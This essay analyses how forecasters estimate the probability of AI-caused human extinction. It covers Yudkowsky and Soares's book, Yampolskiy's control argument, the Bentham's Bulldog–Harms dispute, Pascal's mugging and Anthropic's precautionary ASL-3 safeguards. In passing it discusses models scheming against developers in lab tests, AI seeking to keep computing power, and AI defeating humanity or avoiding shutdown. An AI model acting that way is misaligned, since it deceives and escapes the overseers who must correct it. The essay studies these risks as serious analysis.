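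The usual source for the middle range is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In August 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. The post *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* gives a reason for such limits: alignment research has no settled theory, and recent surprises have gone in both directions.

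Karnofsky's remark was about one scenario, in which developers build transformative AI very soon. A reader who gave that scenario a 20% chance, and takeover a 10% chance within it, would get only a 2% chance of takeover from it. The range of 10% to 90% also can't work as a general rule, for the same reason that fixed clipping limits can't. If ten unrelated catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 65%. An estimate in that range may well be right for AI takeover, but somebody has to argue for it from facts about AI.

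### The evidence each figure needs

The remaining requirement is to match certainty to evidence, which is easier to do in log odds. An observation that is ten times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't adds 3.3 bits of evidence for doom. Someone who starts at even odds needs eight such observations, all independent, to reach Yampolskiy's eight nines, or four equally strong ones against doom to reach LeCun's 0.01%. If LeCun meant his comparison with an asteroid literally, he needs more than four, because the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million per century, which is 20 bits from even odds.

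Even four independent observations of that strength are hard to name. A model scheming against its developers in a laboratory test is probably more likely in a world heading for catastrophe, but such tests would also find some scheming in many safe worlds. Several tests of similar models may also share flaws, so their bits of evidence can't simply be added together.

Even odds are a convenient starting point for these sums, but not a neutral one. A person might reasonably start at one in a million for the chance that a given new technology will end humanity. They would need about 20 bits of evidence to reach 50%, and 46 or 47 to reach Yampolskiy's top figure. LeCun's 0.01% would be nearly 7 bits above their starting point. This may explain why people on both sides think the other side is overconfident. A 97% chance of safety seems too high to someone who starts at 50%, but too low to someone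 who starts at one in a million.

Most of the support for either extreme comes from arguments, so the forecaster also has to allow for the argument being wrong, using the formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. For illustration, suppose there is a 1% chance that Yampolskiy's argument fails, and a 50% chance of doom if it does. Then p(doom) is 0.99 × 99.999999% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 99.5%. Suppose, also for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that LeCun's argument fails, and a 10% chance of doom if it does. Then p(doom) is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.5%.

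No believable inputs produce eight nines after this adjustment. If the chance of doom would be 50% were the argument wrong, the argument could have at most about a 2 in 100 million chance of failing. No argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet is that reliable. LeCun's figure is easier to defend. If his argument has a 1% chance of failing, and doom would have only a 1% chance even then, the result is 0.02%. But he would have to defend both inputs, and a 1% chance of failure is very low for a forecast about future AI.

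The adjustment still allows figures like 95% or 1%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar adjustment in June 2024. He said his own impression was above 50%, but his estimate after considering everything, including other people's views, was 10% to 20%.

### Reasons for near-certain doom

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A review in Arc puts Soares's estimate above 95%. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will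 fail.

The premise about what an AI would want depends on how developers train it. Training rewards behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same behaviour. In an example from the book's online material, which Harms quotes, developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about moving its arm smoothly, or about approving looks from its owner. Either drive would get the barn painted, but a much more intelligent version of the AI could pursue it in ways nobody intended.

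Soares has also argued that survival requires many separate things to go right. If it took seven independent successes, each with a 70% chance, humanity's chance would be about 8%. Extreme figures require a much longer list, since the eight nines are equivalent to survival depending on 27 fair coins all landing heads. The successes are also unlikely to be independent, because a world careful enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the next.

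Yampolskiy argues that people can't control a superintelligence indefinitely, because they can't fully predict or check a system more intelligent than they are, and a single failure could be fatal. A moderate risk can become a near-certainty when it is repeated every year. An independent risk of 17% a year leaves about a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving a century, while about 7% a year leaves 1 in 1,000.

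Here too, the weak point is the assumption that each year's risk is independent. If humanity had lived alongside superintelligence for 50 years, it would probably have learned how to do so, and the risk in year 51 would be much lower. Harms, who is very pessimistic, makes the same point about a risk of 1% a year, which would compound to 63% over a century if you never updated on having survived. And if there is even a 1% chance of finding a lasting solution before a disaster, p(doom) can't be above 99%.

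Another argument for a high p(doom) starts from ignorance. Most possible arrangements of the atoms in the solar system contain no living humans, so someone with no idea what a superintelligence would do should expect one of those. A reply under *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* compares the situation to an airliner whose pilot controls only the engines. The pilot can't say where the plane will come down, but few of the possible landings are good. Someone else responds that a ship without steering floats around harmlessly.

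The argument from ignorance depends on what you count. If you treat every number of survivors from zero to ten billion as equally likely, extinction has a chance of one in ten billion. You need a reason to think a superintelligence would rearrange the world thoroughly to justify counting arrangements of atoms instead, and the two sides disagree partly about whether it would.

Several reviewers accept much of the book but reject its certainty. *Book Review* would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees. According to a December 2025 review in Lawfare, the thesis depends on open questions, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise the book for its lack of evidence. If a theory of doom predicts friendly behaviour from AI until the moment it can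 win, and a theory of safety predicts friendly behaviour throughout, then friendly behaviour today has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither theory. That is a problem for anyone who claims to be very confident in either one.

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites Yudkowsky's record, including an old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That miss is a good reason to trust his stated confidence less. The wider history of failed doom predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. The review also acknowledges that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

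### Reasons for near-certain safety

Andreessen's main reason, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), is that AI "is not a living being" that evolution has prepared to fight for survival. LeCun has similarly argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into AI systems' goals.

Harms thinks training could produce the drives that evolution produced in animals. A system that loses computing power or time usually does worse at its task, so training may reward it for holding on to both. This is far from proof that AI will seek power, but even a small chance that Harms is right is enough to undermine an estimate as low as 0.01%.

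A takeover also faces practical obstacles. An AI would need materials, laboratories and electricity, which people currently control, and people would fight back. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, suspects that people worried about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, and so treat a slight pressure towards more independent AI systems as irresistible. Her point is a good reason to lower an estimate of 99%, but it is weaker support for an estimate of 0.01%, which depends on the obstacles holding against systems that don't exist yet.

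Sceptics can also point to superforecasters, who mostly put the risk below 1%. Superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the olympiad and other benchmarks, but that does not show they were wrong about whether capable AI would kill people.

### The argument over 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed the book and gave his own probability that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He calculated it by multiplying five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed.

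| Possible safeguard | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| People see warning signs and shut them down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The product of the last column is 2.6%. The blogger called even this risk insane, and used the same reasoning to argue against near-certainty. With a 90% chance of failure at each of the five stages, the chance of doom would be only 59%.

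In his 2026 reply, Harms accuses the blogger of what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People who break an event into many stages tend to give each stage a moderate probability, forget other routes to the same outcome, and update too little on each earlier failure. Harms says the blogger counts more ordinary training as a reason to expect success at the next stage, even after supposing that such training has already failed to make AI safe. That failure would mean alignment is harder than the blogger expected, so he can't count more of the same training as a reason to expect success.

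Harms also breaks the shutdown stage into five steps. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned afterwards. At 80% each, the chance of all five is 33%, well below the blogger's 60%. Putting 33% into the table raises the total from 2.6% to about 4.4%. If we also lower the chance that better alignment methods work from 70% to 40%, to allow for ordinary training having failed, the total is about 8.7%.

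The blogger had anticipated the charge. He pointed out that each of his numbers is already conditional on the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when an argument needs several things to be true. He is right that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but Harms's objection is to the numbers. Harms's five-step version of the shutdown stage can be abused in the same way, since anyone can make a safeguard look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps.

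Harms concludes that anyone who gives doom less than a 5% chance if somebody builds superintelligence is overconfident or uninformed. The blogger gives it 2.9% on the same assumption, which is less than one bit away. The blogger also gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as misuse, and Harms says that doom from misuse still counts as doom. With most of that 8% included, the blogger's total exceeds 5%. For comparison, LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's highest figure are about 40 bits apart.

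Harms grants that it's fair to call Yudkowsky overconfident, but says the book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, not that readers should be 90% sure of it. He thinks the authors' confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, and that no single book should make a reader that sure. A commenter under the LessWrong version, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, objects that plenty of other researchers also know of no working solution but are nowhere near 99% sure. Another replies that those researchers place substantial hope in unknown unknowns, and that Yudkowsky is right not to.

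In the argument-failure formula, this disagreement is about how likely humanity is to survive if the case for doom has missed something. If that chance is 50%, a p(doom) of 99.5% allows the case at most a 1% chance of being wrong, which would make it about as reliable as published medical research, going by the retraction rates that Ord and colleagues estimated. If the chance of survival is only 5%, as the airliner comparison suggests, a p(doom) of 99.5% allows the case a 10% chance of being wrong. Yudkowsky's figure therefore depends on defending that 5% separately, with reasons that would hold even if the book's main argument were mistaken.

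## What follows when a risk is not zero

If nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe, Cromwell's rule requires forecasters to give it a probability above 0. The rule doesn't specify how far above, so it doesn't show that everyone must take the risk seriously.

With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-trillion chance means 0.008. A government that would pay up to $10 million to save a life should therefore pay up to $80 billion to remove the first risk, but only $80,000 to remove the second. Counting future generations would raise both amounts, but the first would still be a million times the second.

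The inference also proves too much. Nobody can completely rule out an alien invasion, or that a ban on AI would doom humanity by preventing AI from stopping a future plague, so "You can't rule it out" is an argument both for a ban and against one. Choosing between a ban and no ban requires estimating which danger is greater.

Yudkowsky describes a comic version of the mistake in *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*. He told a man who doubted evolution that humans and chimpanzees share 98% of their DNA, and the man suggested that this was a coincidence. Yudkowsky put the odds against that at about 2 to the power of 750 million to one. "But there's still a chance, right?" the man replied. He treated any probability above 0 as enough reason to keep his belief. By that standard, no evidence could change his mind, which is the stubbornness Lindley wanted to prevent.

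Yudkowsky admits that his figure was overconfident. He can't remember where he got it, and people who calculate such odds have surely been wrong more often than those odds imply. Scientists also later revised the 98% to 95%. Allowing for such errors makes a coincidence much more likely than he said, but still far too unlikely to believe.

### Pascal's mugging

A small probability can still matter if the stakes are high enough, but this reasoning leads to absurd results when the stakes have no limit. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless paid $5. In this notation for enormous numbers, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again.

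One common way of setting priors halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. But a short program can describe an enormous number, so the number of threatened deaths can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks. Someone who simply multiplies the two then has to pay the $5. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate this way would let tiny probabilities override everything else. He would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution.

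*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a magical reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger asks, "we are all fallible, right?" and requests an exact probability. Pascal eventually says one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. After subtracting the day he would give up, Pascal's expected gain is about 99 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

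Cromwell's rule stops Pascal from assigning the mugger's promise a probability of 0, but it doesn't require him to pay. He pays because he keeps the probability at one in 10 quadrillion however much the mugger promises, and because he puts no limit on how valuable a reward can be. He is more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a modest promise but a much lower chance of delivering 20,000 livres.

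He could also limit how much any reward can be worth to him. If the limit were a million happy days, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of a reward would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. But such limits can have strange results too. If an empty world is worth 0 and a world with n good lives is worth 1 − 1/n², then ten good lives for certain are worth 0.99, which is more than a 90% chance of any number of good lives, however large.

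Few arguments about AI risk are muggings of this kind. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, also called *Pascal's mugging*, says the term applies only when the probabilities are very small and the stakes very high, and that people sometimes misapply it when only the stakes are extreme. Someone who wants to reduce a 5% chance of catastrophe reasons like someone who buys fire insurance, although they still have to justify the 5% estimate.

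### Huw Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) proposes that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

He bases an acceptable level of risk on commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He suggests this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

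It isn't clear what would count as a flight. If each new model release counts as one, and companies release 100 models a year, the risk adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over a century. The benchmark is also lenient in one respect, since a plane carries perhaps 150 people and extinction would kill everyone. For an AI release to cause no more expected deaths than a flight, its chance of causing extinction would have to be about 2 in a quadrillion. No safety argument is reliable enough to establish a probability that low, so requiring one would forbid every release, whatever the evidence.

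The cost of the response matters too. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the value of what we could lose times the reduction in the probability of losing it, so even a large risk doesn't justify a precaution that wouldn't reduce it. At $10 million a life, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. An $8 million inquiry would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 10 billion, while a pause in AI development costing $8 trillion would have to lower it by more than 1 in 10,000. A risk can therefore be large enough to study but too small to justify a pause.

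Price considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by claiming a big enough catastrophe. He calls it reasonable, and answers that decision-makers will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the objection isn't relevant to AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". This reply works only if expert estimates, such as the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, have some value. Cromwell's rule can't support it, because a probability of one in a trillion would also satisfy the rule.

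Price has another argument that depends less on experts. Anyone who wants to ignore the risk has to be extremely sure, and should allow for being mistaken. A sceptic might be 99% sure that AI can't cause extinction, and put the chance at 1% if that is wrong. Their overall probability would be 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times his aviation figure, so by his standard they shouldn't ignore the risk. But the result depends on both of the sceptic's numbers, which Cromwell's rule doesn't provide.

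### A response fixed in advance

"We can't rule it out" is a better reason to act when people have agreed in advance how to respond. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set capability thresholds for the company's AI models. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests showed that a model was far enough below the thresholds, the company would apply its baseline safeguards, called ASL-2 (for "AI Safety Level"). If it couldn't show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and use the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

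In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It did better than its predecessor on some tasks related to these weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and was applying it "as a precautionary measure". The safeguards included programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with such weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and might remove the protections if further tests showed the model didn't need them.

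"Rule out" has a weaker meaning here than in Cromwell's rule. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4 for Opus 4. Tests could either rule out such a need or fail to, but no amount of testing can bring the probability of a catastrophe to exactly 0. Anthropic also expected the checking programs to add only moderately to its computing costs, and it could reverse its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 later.

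The same uncertainty was less persuasive outside the company. Looking back in February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards to its own models anyway, but acknowledged that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. People who haven't agreed in advance to act on uncertainty will want some reason to think the risk is large.

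### Whether the estimates can guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that anyone can give governments a usable estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones. But extinction by AI has no close precedent, and nobody has a reliable theory of it.

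Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record is very little evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first forecaster gets the better log score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million risks 10,000-fold without anyone being able to tell from their scores.

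They also argue that forecasters who are unsure have an incentive to exaggerate by choosing the higher end of the range, because the log score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the estimate with the best expected score is also the right one for calculating expected deaths. For someone who finds 1% and 0.01% equally plausible, that estimate is the average, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure.

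Their main concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and "forecasters said 5%" isn't one. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions do harm, while Price puts it on those who would dismiss the risk, because extinction would be far worse. Each side wants to avoid a different mistake, and comparing the two requires some idea of how likely each is.

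Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that the policies should also do good if the risk is high, which seems fair. Their essay also predicts that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they "have not tried to quantify probabilities" and recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that governments can set "speculative" risks apart and give them less priority.

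Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends putting numbers on unprecedented events. If experts report that people are "unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, they might mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might plan differently for each. Giving a number doesn't mean claiming to know a lot. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a biased coin if you have no idea which way it is biased. Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

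Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him in principle, and object only to using these numbers in policy. A forecaster can say 5% to be clear, and a legislator can reasonably decide that this estimate alone doesn't justify passing an expensive law. The legislator still needs some view of the risk, because refusing makes sense only if the law would do too little good to justify its cost.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) goes further and objects to p(doom) itself, because no outcome could show that an estimate of 30% was wrong. The same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, but you can check a weather forecaster over hundreds of days, and nobody can do that for human extinction. A single outcome could refute only an estimate of 0% or 100%, the two values that Cromwell's rule forbids.

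Andreessen's 0% is a problem because no evidence can revise it, but the essay is wrong to call it "a logical impossibility". The essay argues that nobody can rule out something that has never happened and whose conditions nobody has tested. But a person can give doom a probability of 0 and its absence a probability of 1 without contradicting themselves, and subjective probabilities only have to be consistent with one another, as the essay itself explains.

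The Cosmos Institute wants institutions to fund several approaches, look for cheap and reversible measures, and set thresholds for observable harms, rather than rely on a headline number. Decisions made this way depend less on the exact probability, as the ASL-3 case shows. But a budget still implies a probability. At $10 million a life, spending $80 billion to prevent extinction makes sense only if it lowers the risk by at least one in a million.

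### Humility in one direction

Forecasters can also misuse uncertainty by letting it move their estimates in only one direction. In 2025 one forecaster combined his probabilities for a series of claims about AI and got a p(doom) of 37.5%, which seemed far too high to him. He cut it to about 3.4% by multiplying it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were much less worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed calm.

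The three factors multiply to 0.09, so he would have ended at 9% even if his model had given doom a probability of 1. He called them Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios, but he applied them to the probability instead of the odds. Applying them to the odds would have given about 5%. He also had no factor above 1, although some of the evidence supported one, such as the superforecasters' miss on the mathematics olympiad.

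In 2026 he decided the method was wrong. New evidence had raised his model's figure to 42.22%, which the old discounts would have cut to 3.8%. He dropped the discount for failed predictions, partly because most people who had predicted doom in the past were not experts in what they warned about. He also dropped the discount for developers and officials. Developers might go ahead because they are racing each other or think the benefits justify the risk, and over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had since signed a statement calling for government action to pace AI progress.

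He still gave weight to the superforecasters, whose median was a 0.88% chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050. This time he averaged their figure with his own, giving theirs 60% of the weight, and got 17.42%. Averaging can move an estimate up as well as down, so it avoids the main fault of the old method. But he admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary, and so is the choice to average probabilities rather than log odds. Averaging log odds with the same weights would have given him about 4.9%.
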